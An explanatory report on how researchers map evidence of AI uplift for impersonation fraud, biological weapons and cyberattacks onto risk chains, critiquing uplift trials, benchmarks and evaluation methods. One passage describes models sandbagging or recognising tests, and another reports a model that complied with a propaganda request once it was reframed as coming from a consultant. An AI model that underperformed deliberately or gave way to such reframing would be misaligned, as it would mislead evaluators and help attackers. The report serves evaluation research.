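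The ratio U doesn't show how much harm a tool adds. A tool that raises a fraudster's success from 1 call in 1,000 to 3 has the same U as one that raises it from 300 to 900, although the first adds two victims per 1,000 calls and the second adds 600. An analyst should therefore also record the success rates with and without the tool. The ratio becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, and they want it to receive the highest level of scrutiny, but in a small trial it may be luck. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would have a 60% chance of containing no successes.

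The framework calls for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Published trials have fallen well short. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine, most of them about biological or chemical weapons, one about cybersecurity and none about fraud. Four don't report the number of participants, and only one released its data. Some researchers consider large samples the wrong goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's work, because regulators aren't waiting for a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions can show an analyst which link the AI system affects, but not how large the effect is.

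Even a large trial usually tests a proxy, since asking volunteers to defraud pensioners would be unethical. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. Their suggested threshold for an adequate proxy is unclear. The main text requires the proxy to explain a quarter of the variation in the other task, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, but the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. An analyst could infer little about the real task from a proxy that met only the weaker threshold.

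### The fraud map, filled in

Recent studies offer some evidence on links 1 and 2. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used generative AI to turn people's public social media data into spear-phishing emails (fraudulent emails tailored to one recipient). One group of participants rated these emails, and another rated phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body. The two groups had similar knowledge of phishing, but the group that rated the APWG emails was more suspicious. Among the AI-written emails, the more personalised ones drew less suspicion.

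For link 1, the study suggests that public posts can supply enough detail for a convincing approach, at least for people who post as much as its subjects did. For link 2, its comparison is useful, but if the APWG emails weren't tailored to anyone, part of the difference comes from tailoring, which a patient fraudster could do by hand.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) measured personalisation separately. Across 1,436 ratings of AI-written spear-phishing messages, participants gave an average of 60 out of 100 for convincingness and said they would open the link 37% of the time. The most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalised, but messages one level above the least personalised showed no clear difference from them. This suggests that personal details help modestly. The study compared AI-written messages only with one another, so it doesn't measure uplift. It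 also recorded what people said they would do with a link, whereas the fraud depends on a customer sending £3,000.

The evidence on link 4 comes from listening tests with conflicting results. Barrington and colleagues' participants accepted clones as the real speaker about 80% of the time. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners who heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker answered "different speaker" 41% of the time, so they accepted the clone 59% of the time. But listeners also make mistakes about real voices. Across all 900 pairs with the same speaker, 29% of answers were "different". Since 400 of those pairs contained clones, the rate for the other 500 must have been about 19%, if each pair drew a similar number of answers. On that estimate, using a clone instead of the real voice accounts for about 22 of the 41 percentage points.

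Other tests measure whether people can tell that a voice is artificial. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played participants 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some recorded by people and some generated by AI. Average accuracy was below chance. Participants relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current systems can reproduce, and they often mistook real people for machines. This is weaker evidence for link 4 than it looks because, as *The Voiceprint Fallacy* points out, detecting an artificial voice and recognising a particular person are different tasks. A customer may not realise that a voice is artificial but still know that it isn't her grandson's.

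None of these tests reproduces the call. In *VIPBench*, listeners had two recordings to compare, while the customer has only her memory of her grandson's voice. That may make her easier to deceive, and so may a story about a car crash that explains why he sounds odd. But she also knows how he talks and what he calls her, which may make her harder to deceive. We can't tell from the listening tests which effect is larger.

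| Link | Studies | Fit | Comparison | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target and details | *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* | Proxy | APWG phishing emails | Whether this customer's family posts enough |
| 2. Message or voice | *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*; *Engineered Persuasion* | Proxy | APWG emails; less personalised AI messages | Uplift over a fraudster who writes his own messages |
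| 3. Contact reaches her | Not searched | – | – | Telephone companies' records of blocked and answered calls |
| 4. She believes it | Barrington and colleagues; *VIPBench*; *Can You Tell It's AI?* | Proxy | Real recordings | Belief during a live call from a supposed relative |
| 5. She sends the money | Not searched | – | – | Interviews with people who believed such calls |
| 6. Bank neither stops nor recovers it | Not searched | – | – | Banks' data on stopped and recovered payments |

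The results for links 1, 2 and 4 all concern messages and voices that participants had already received, and no participant had to hand over savings, so links 3, 5 and 6 are blank. Evidence on those links would come from telephone companies, banks and victims, not from listening tests. An analyst who hasn't checked those sources should write "not searched", and should write "no evidence" only after searching them and finding none. Links 1, 2 and 4 also meet the definition of a coverage gap, because every entry for them is a proxy.

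### Measures that stop short of the harm

A map of one fraud can be sparse because few people have studied that fraud. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across a much larger literature. It extracted 791 measures from 257 computing papers that proposed ways to measure whether AI systems follow ethical principles.

For each measure, the team recorded the part of the system it examined, the attribute it measured, the hazard it could signal and the harm that might follow. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently, then met to agree on a common approach. The team coded the rest together. The lead author handled most of these and consulted the second researcher when needed.

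Over half of the measures Rismani and colleagues reviewed examined the model, 43% examined its output (some examined both), and only a quarter examined how users interacted with the output. They found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. The HONEST score, one of the measures in the review, counts how many of a model's sentence completions contain offensive language. It can show that a model produces insults, but not who read them or what happened next. In a risk chain, the score would be evidence for an early link, with nothing connecting that link to the harm.

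The review's search ended in early 2024, concentrated on systems built for particular applications, and included only papers that proposed a measure, so it could have missed a later study that tested an existing measure against real harm. The result is still striking for a collection of this size, since a general wish to prevent harm motivated many of the papers.

Only 213 of the measures, about 27%, had a criterion for interpreting the result. Without such a criterion, an analyst can't tell what a score means for a link. For instance, a convincingness rating of 60 out of 100 might be far more than a fraudster needs if he makes 500 calls, but too little if he makes only one.

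### Why a count of questions doesn't measure evidence

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, tried to measure coverage by counting questions. They compared 194,955 questions from six widely used question sets with the model characteristics that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists for developers to consider when assessing severe risks. The comparison used 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do).

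There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Five experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least two experts labelling a fifth of them independently. The researchers then compared three models' labels with the experts' and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched the experts' most closely. The model then read each question and its answer and listed every characteristic that the question tested, that a correct answer required, or that was the question's main concern.

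The six question sets that Prandi and colleagues examined had no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research. They had 5 questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities. The six sets don't cover the whole field. Prandi and colleagues left out sets that purely tested coding, and they acknowledged that developers also commission specialised tests, often in confidence. Their survey of developers' reports listed a SecureBio benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but it wasn't among the six, which makes the low count for biology less surprising.

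High counts can mislead even more. Harmful manipulation had the highest coverage, at 88%. The researchers calculated this figure by treating five characteristics as parts of manipulation, adding up the questions for each, and dividing by the size of the corpus. Two of these characteristics, hallucination and discriminatory bias, made up about 94% of the total. Only 642 questions were directly about manipulation, persuasion or deception. The sum also counts some questions more than once, because a question could have several labels.

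Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that these questions test hallucination only incidentally, because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. A multiple-choice question about anatomy could therefore raise the coverage of manipulation without providing evidence about whether a model can deceive a pensioner.

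Adding questions to an evaluation makes its score more precise but not more relevant. If a model answers 80% of persuasion questions correctly, the standard error of that score is 4 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.4 with 10,000. But if the score differs from the model's success rate on the telephone by 30 points, the extra 9,900 questions have hardly helped. A single trial in which volunteers receive realistic calls could be better evidence for link 4 than all 10,000 questions.

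### How far coders agree

Since mapping depends on judgement, researchers often have two people code the same items and report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far they agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The correction matters when a label is rare. If two coders each assign 5% of evaluations to link 6, they would agree on 90.5% of evaluations by chance. Actual agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of only 0.47.

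In *Bench-2-CoP*, Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which is high by usual standards. These are averages over a sample in which 477 of the 597 questions came from two of the six question sets. Only 30 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the exam's questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination. This looks like a labelling error, because there is no obvious reason for three-quarters of a difficult exam to test whether a model would cause harm. Prandi and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the exam's designers gave harmful use a high priority.

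*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, the Systemic Risk Index, that groups 19 existing benchmarks under the four risks in the EU Code. Two people who graded the same sample of model responses agreed with a kappa of 0.82, and the two AI graders agreed with people almost as well, at 0.78 and 0.79. On manipulation, the AI graders did worse, at 0.66 and 0.71. These figures measure agreement about whether a response was harmful, not about whether a benchmark belongs under a particular risk, and Emmerson and colleagues accept that reasonable experts may disagree about where a benchmark belongs.

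On the website, users can open each risk to see the benchmarks behind its score. They can also switch between an average and a worst case, which takes each test item's lowest score across several versions of the request. Scores for the 18 models were roughly 15 to 37 points lower in the worst case. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72 out of 100, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50. The worst case suits the fraud better, because a fraudster whose request is refused can reword it and keep whatever works.

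Showing the evidence didn't fully solve the problem of interpretation. In a survey of 21 people who explored the website, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent.

### When a model recognises the test

A model's behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Vaccaro and colleagues note that models can "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability, in public evaluations. In a test of link 2, a sandbagging model would write a clumsy script, and the analyst would underestimate its ability. If the same test measured safeguards, the model might refuse a request that it would accept from a paying customer, and the analyst would overestimate its safeguards. Both errors make the fraud look harder than it is. In a test of ability, a model that has memorised the answers will look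 more capable than it is.

Emmerson and colleagues tried to make their tests less recognisable. They reworded the original requests, then placed them in simulated workplaces with instructions, documents and earlier conversation. For example, Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request for help with divisive propaganda but complied when the request appeared to come from a consultant with a government client.

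The simulated workplaces raised some models' safety scores and lowered others'. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 72 on the original requests to 52, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 87 to 93. These changes don't measure test recognition alone, because the scenarios also added pressure and gave the model a role to play. Some scenarios may also have changed the request. A human checker found that 83% of sampled reworded and simulated versions preserved the original harm, but only half of the reworded manipulation requests did.

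An analyst can add a note to the model field stating whether the evaluators checked if the model recognized it was being tested, and how they checked. If they didn't, a poor result on a dangerous task shows only that the model didn't do the task that time, and a refusal shows only that the safeguard worked in a test. This problem affects the listening studies at link 4 less, because participants judged finished recordings and a voice-cloning tool has no obvious way to distinguish a researcher from a fraudster.

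## What does the map show for biological weapons?

Researchers have studied biological weapons far more than impersonation fraud, so an analyst has more evidence to place on the map. Open policy literature describes the chain in broad stages: an actor decides to cause harm, makes a plan, chooses or designs an agent, acquires materials, produces the agent, tests it and releases it. A chain for a specific scenario would split most of these stages into several links, but the broad version is enough to show where the published evidence falls, and it does not help an attacker.

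### The evidence in December 2024

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2024 and tabulated four studies in which people used language models to plan a biological attack: a student exercise by Soice and colleagues, the RAND study of attack planning, an OpenAI study, and Anthropic's tests of its Claude 3 model.

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
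| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone. The four studies support this only weakly. A small study can miss a real effect, and Anthropic published too little detail to judge its result. The studies are also less independent than they look, because one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of them.

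All four studies also covered only information gathering and planning, not the later steps that require materials, equipment and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and access to materials. If that is right, better plans might do little to help anyone else carry out an attack.

They also reviewed *biological tools*, AI models trained on biological data for tasks such as predicting a protein's structure. They found no known case of anyone using one to cause harm, and judged the tools too unreliable and too dependent on scarce data to pose more than a limited risk.

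Because of these gaps, Peppin and colleagues recommended "whole-chain risk analysis", in which researchers study how language models and biological tools affect access to materials, specialised skills and laboratories, as well as what the models know about biology. They also wanted experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. They described biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but warned readers not to take this as a dismissal of the risk.

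### Developers' later risk designations

The conclusion about immediate risk applied to the models of 2024, and developers soon changed their own assessments. In April 2025 OpenAI still placed o3 and o4-mini below its "High" threshold for biological capability, but their system card described them as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology that July, with ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic had already placed Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 in May, a stricter designation than its earlier models had received. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so partly because novices in its own trials had shown notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon.

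A designation of this kind is a decision to apply stronger protections and doesn't measure how likely an attack is. The trials behind such decisions have been small. Zhang and colleagues say earlier uplift studies had around eight to ten participants.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes a recent trial in which AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. This may be one of Anthropic's trials, so an analyst would need to check that before counting it as separate evidence. The report adds that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It still describes the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed and calls for larger studies.

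These results undermine the conclusion that current models pose no immediate risk. The complaint about coverage still stands, because troubleshooting on a screen is quite different from doing the physical work. Studies published in 2026 have begun to test later stages.

### Planning and design

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could consult several language models and compare their answers in one condition, and had only the internet in the other. Ten participants with no scientific background alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked in one.

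Novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", according to the abstract, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4, which is still a large uplift. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 0.49, while the novices with AI scored 0.25. For tasks like these, testing people with AI can understate how much the AI could help a user who simply copied its answers.

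AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without. Both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the need to search the literature. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

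The study also reports that about 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This figure is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would resist a real attacker, because it includes participants who never mentioned them.

For the design stage, an analyst also needs evidence on AI-enabled biological tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, distinguishes their threat from that of language models because the tools can help with the design itself. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created the index, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The two organizations identified more than 1,100 tools released since 2019.

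According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the index rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools fell into both categories. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

This kind of inventory shows what is available to an attacker, but not whether a particular attacker could use it. Some tools are also more dangerous than others. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, focuses on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or experimental planning, and gives less attention to many defensive and analytical tools.

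Using a biological tool normally takes expertise, and an AI agent might supply it. Lee, Worland and colleagues tested this for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), using agents based on seven language models. Many of the agents scored at or near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic scenario and they had to work out which function it needed. Refusals don't explain the drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

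Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two tools on simple tasks. The agents could do this, but most failed some of the time, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. The researchers also varied how much biological detail the instructions contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge, but more detail did not reliably help. An analyst filling in the skill field of the evidence map therefore can't assume that an expert would get much more from these agents than a novice would.

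The study shows that agents can take the first steps with biological tools, but not that the resulting designs would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated designs often fail and need laboratory testing. It also describes how researchers used an AI model to generate a substantially modified virus. The virus infects bacteria, not people, so the result shows that design at this scale is possible, but not that anyone could design a human pathogen.

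### From a design to physical DNA

An attacker may need equipment, money and many kinds of material. Recent studies of acquisition have focused on DNA, because obtaining it is the step where a digital design becomes physical.

*Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (Brady, Lee et al., RAND, 2026) tested agents based on eight models, with access to a simulated DNA-making machine. The agents had to design DNA for a harmless fluorescent marker and for a segment of an influenza virus. Models older than GPT-5 consistently missed one small requirement, which would have stopped the DNA from fitting together. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, including expert review.

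The researchers also made the DNA that one agent had designed for the harmless marker and put it into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light as intended. The agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes. This is stronger evidence than a score from a simulation, but one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and skilled staff did the laboratory work.

Four of the eight models refused every request involving influenza. Two of them also refused about half the requests for the harmless marker, which suggests that the type of task partly triggered the refusals. The RAND team did not seriously try to get past the refusals and cautioned against reading them as effective protection. An analyst should therefore record the safeguards as present but largely untested.

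*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) builds the risk chain into the evaluation itself. One of its seven principles for biosecurity tests is that the tasks should "collectively assess a risk chain". Each of its three tasks corresponds to a step towards obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. One covers the design of DNA fragments, another tests the screening that suppliers apply to orders, and the last requires code for a laboratory robot that joins fragments.

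Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience $200 per task to work for up to five hours without AI. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Task | Experts' average | Models' scores | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Supplier screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |
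| Laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |

According to the abstract, every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. For the screening task, this can only apply to the four models with usable scores. Three other models refused every attempt, and one more refused over nine in ten. The researchers left refused attempts out of the averages, so the scores only measure performance on attempts the models did not refuse.

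The scores also include partial credit, so they aren't probabilities that a link succeeds. A model could score well by meeting most of the criteria for a set of fragments, even if the fragments don't fit together and are useless to the attacker.

The experts were probably better than their scores suggest, because every task required programming. A biologist designing fragments would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand, and some of the experts' mistakes were in their code rather than their biology. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future comparisons let people use their usual tools.

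The researchers also tested the robot task in a laboratory. A model wrote code for a real robot while a human assistant sent it photographs and any error messages. All three attempts joined the DNA correctly. The model did better than in the simulation, probably because the assistant kept returning errors until the code ran. A test on a computer can therefore underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. Three attempts are still very few, since a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed on all three one time in eight.

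The tasks follow a chain, but the researchers scored each one separately, so the benchmark is not an end-to-end test. SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes the tasks as proxies for a "slice" of the pathway. Its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that many technical and logistical barriers lie outside the test, and that the results don't show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

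### Production in a real laboratory

The best evidence on production comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, in up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

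Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a long list. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At growing cells, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

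Too few people finished for the main result to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison. But the pooled estimate makes a very large effect on individual tasks unlikely.

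They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps in each task follow one another, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. The results still suggest that AI helped people get started and make progress, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

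Participants in the trial who had AI asked for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often, because the models frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, possibly because watching somebody handle cells teaches a novice more than reading instructions.

Some of this may already have changed. Brady and colleagues later found a divide between older and newer models in DNA design, and participants used the older ones for most of the trial because GPT-5 only became available to them on day 28. Newer models might give better advice about sequences, but it is harder to say whether they would improve anyone's laboratory technique. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, recommends repeating such studies regularly.

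### How both novice studies can be right

Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift, while Hong and colleagues found little or none. Both studies mainly used models from mid-2025, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference. Chance doesn't explain it well either. If novices without AI are right 5% of the time, Zhang and colleagues' result implies that AI makes them between about 2.4 and 5.3 times as accurate. This range barely overlaps with the 0.74 to 2.62 that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks.

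The most likely explanation is that the studies tested different links. Zhang and colleagues' participants only had to submit an answer or a piece of code, and a model could supply either. Hong and colleagues' participants had to do physical work based on advice, repeat that work over several days and notice when something had gone wrong.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the two studies, reaches much the same view, that the knowledge barriers are falling faster than the physical ones. But the studies differed in other ways too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in testing language models, while Hong and colleagues gave everyone just four hours of training. More skilled users might have got more from the same models in the laboratory.

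A strong result for planning still matters when the result for production is weak. If AI helps more novices reach the laboratory stage, more may get through it even if their chances there stay the same. The laboratory result also applies only to novices who do the work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* points to a case that neither study covers, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The barriers that stopped most of Hong and colleagues' participants would then largely disappear. The robot runs in *ABC-Bench* are relevant here, but they covered a single procedure and had a human assistant.

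There is even less evidence on scenarios with skilled attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes people with existing expertise more efficient. The RAND and OpenAI studies from 2024 included people with biological training, but both tested only planning. For a trained team, production may be the easy part, in which case uplift in design would matter more.

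### The stages with little or no evidence

Placed side by side, the studies cover the middle of the chain much better than its ends.

| Stage | Evidence | Fit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | None in these studies | – | Whether AI affects who wants to attack |
| Planning | The four early studies; Zhang and colleagues | Proxy | Whether anyone could carry out the plans |
| Design | Zhang and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; the Global Risk Index | Proxy | Whether the designs work outside a computer |
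| Acquisition | *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis*; Liu and colleagues | Proxy, for DNA only | Other materials, equipment and money |
| Production | Hong and colleagues; the robot runs by Liu and colleagues | Proxy | Newer models, skilled users and a complete run |
| Testing | None in these studies | – | Whether AI could replace or shorten testing |
| Release | None in these studies | – | Whether AI helps at all |

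Even the better-covered rows are coverage gaps under the fraud map's definition, because every entry is a proxy. Hong and colleagues' trial comes closest to the real activity, but participants worked on separate tasks instead of carrying one project through to the end. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a novice acting alone would have had to arrange first. Liu and colleagues list purchasing materials among the capabilities that future tests could cover.

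The blank row for testing may matter most. If Montague is right that learning how an engineered organism would spread is by far the hardest step, these studies provide no evidence on the bottleneck for the most dangerous agents. A model could then do very well on every test in the table without making an attack with such an agent much more likely. The tests also wouldn't show whether AI could make that step easier.

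Defenders can still act on stages that nobody has measured. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports on a RAND study from August 2026 that proposes nine measures, including restricting access to sensitive information, disrupting access to materials and improving detection. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, because an attack that is likely to fail is less attractive. Preparedness could also reduce the harm from a release, whether or not AI helped the attacker.

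### Why the evidence is missing

Cost explains part of the gap. Hong and colleagues needed a specialised laboratory for eight weeks and paid their participants by the hour, yet the trial was too small to answer its main question. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio funded the work. Few research groups could afford to repeat the trial for each new generation of models.

Nobody can ethically test whether AI would help a person to release a pathogen, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that legal barriers and treaty obligations make it difficult to study whether AI-designed toxins work. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. These tasks can show whether AI improves a general skill, but the analyst has to argue that the skill carries over to the dangerous case.

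The report also notes that researchers have paid less attention to chemical weapons than to biological ones, and that most evaluations examine one AI system at a time, whereas an attacker could combine several. Because of these gaps, the report leaves open whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Some evidence exists but isn't public. Developers describe their evaluations in varying detail and withhold some results entirely. Liu and colleagues published the models' scores but withheld the instructions for the screening task, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the test. Governments also classify relevant information, especially about states' use of AI.

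Secrecy also affects the early part of the chain. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical bottlenecks they face was confidential. This evidence would help an analyst fill in the row for intent and decide which later stages matter most. An outside analyst who has searched and found nothing should write "nothing published" in those cells, because an intelligence agency or a developer may already have the evidence.

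## What does the map show for cyberattacks?

Researchers can test cyberattacks more fully than biological ones because they can build a computer network, let a model attack it and then delete it. Some of these tests cover dozens of consecutive steps. But the best-known ones start after the attacker has reached the network, and no security team tries to stop the attack.

### The intrusion kill chain

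Cyber defenders had a chain of their own long before anyone tested AI models for hacking. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, described the *intrusion kill chain* while working at Lockheed Martin, an American defence company. They were worried about well-funded groups that run intrusion campaigns lasting several years. Antivirus software and similar tools concentrated on vulnerabilities, and incident response traditionally assumed that an intruder had already succeeded. Hutchins and his co-authors instead divided an intrusion into seven phases:

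1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and chooses a target.
2. Weaponisation: he prepares a malicious file or program.
3. Delivery: it reaches the target.
4. Exploitation: it takes advantage of a weakness and runs.
5. Installation: the attacker gains a lasting presence on the target's systems.
6. Command and control: he communicates with the systems he has compromised.
7. Actions on objectives: he does what he came to do, such as stealing data.

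The name comes from the military, which uses "kill chain" for the steps in finding and striking a target. Black Hat's *Controlling your own battlespace* (2014) quotes the paper's statement that a deficiency in that chain "will interrupt the entire process". By the same reasoning, breaking any one phase of an intrusion stops it.

This is true of a single attempt, but an attacker whose email is blocked by a filter can send another the next day, just as the fraudster can call back with a better story. Some attackers can also skip phases. For example, a dishonest employee with a valid password doesn't need to deliver anything.

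MITRE (2012), the American non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, matched defensive measures to the phases. During reconnaissance, for example, defenders can search public sources for warnings of an attack. After exploitation, they can detect and respond to the intrusion. MITRE also recommended studying past attacks across the whole chain for tell-tale signs, which may make a persistent attacker easier to recognise with each failed attempt.

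### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, applied the kill chain to AI evaluations at Google DeepMind. Defenders can't tell from a high score on a hacking exercise what they should change, so the researchers studied costs. In their view, the main danger is that AI will make expensive phases of an attack cheap. They proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

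The first of the framework's four stages is to choose a basket of attack types. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The basket has seven types: phishing, malware, flooding a service until it stops working, intercepting communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and "zero-day" attacks, which use a weakness that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The data on AI use came from known hacking groups' activity on Google's Gemini models, so it leaves out groups that Google hadn't identified and people who used other companies' models.

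The second stage is to find the bottlenecks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted working days into money at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

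| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Each phase's share of an attack's cost limits how much AI could save there. If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, these attacks would cost 36% less on average. Making installation free would save only 3%.

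A bottleneck here is a phase that takes a substantial share of an attacker's effort, which may not be the phase that stops most attackers. The threshold is also low. An equal share across seven phases would be about 14%, so a phase can count as a bottleneck while taking less effort than average. Because the researchers chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, the survey shows where successful attackers would spend their effort, not where unsuccessful ones got stuck. A phase that stopped 99 attackers out of 100 could still appear to take little effort, because the survey would cover only the one who succeeded.

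In the third stage, evaluators build or choose tests for the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 challenges from a library owned by Pattern Labs, a company that makes security tests. The library is unpublished, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit a weakness, some to avoid detection, and some to pursue a broader goal in a simulated network. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a "flag", using at most 30 commands.

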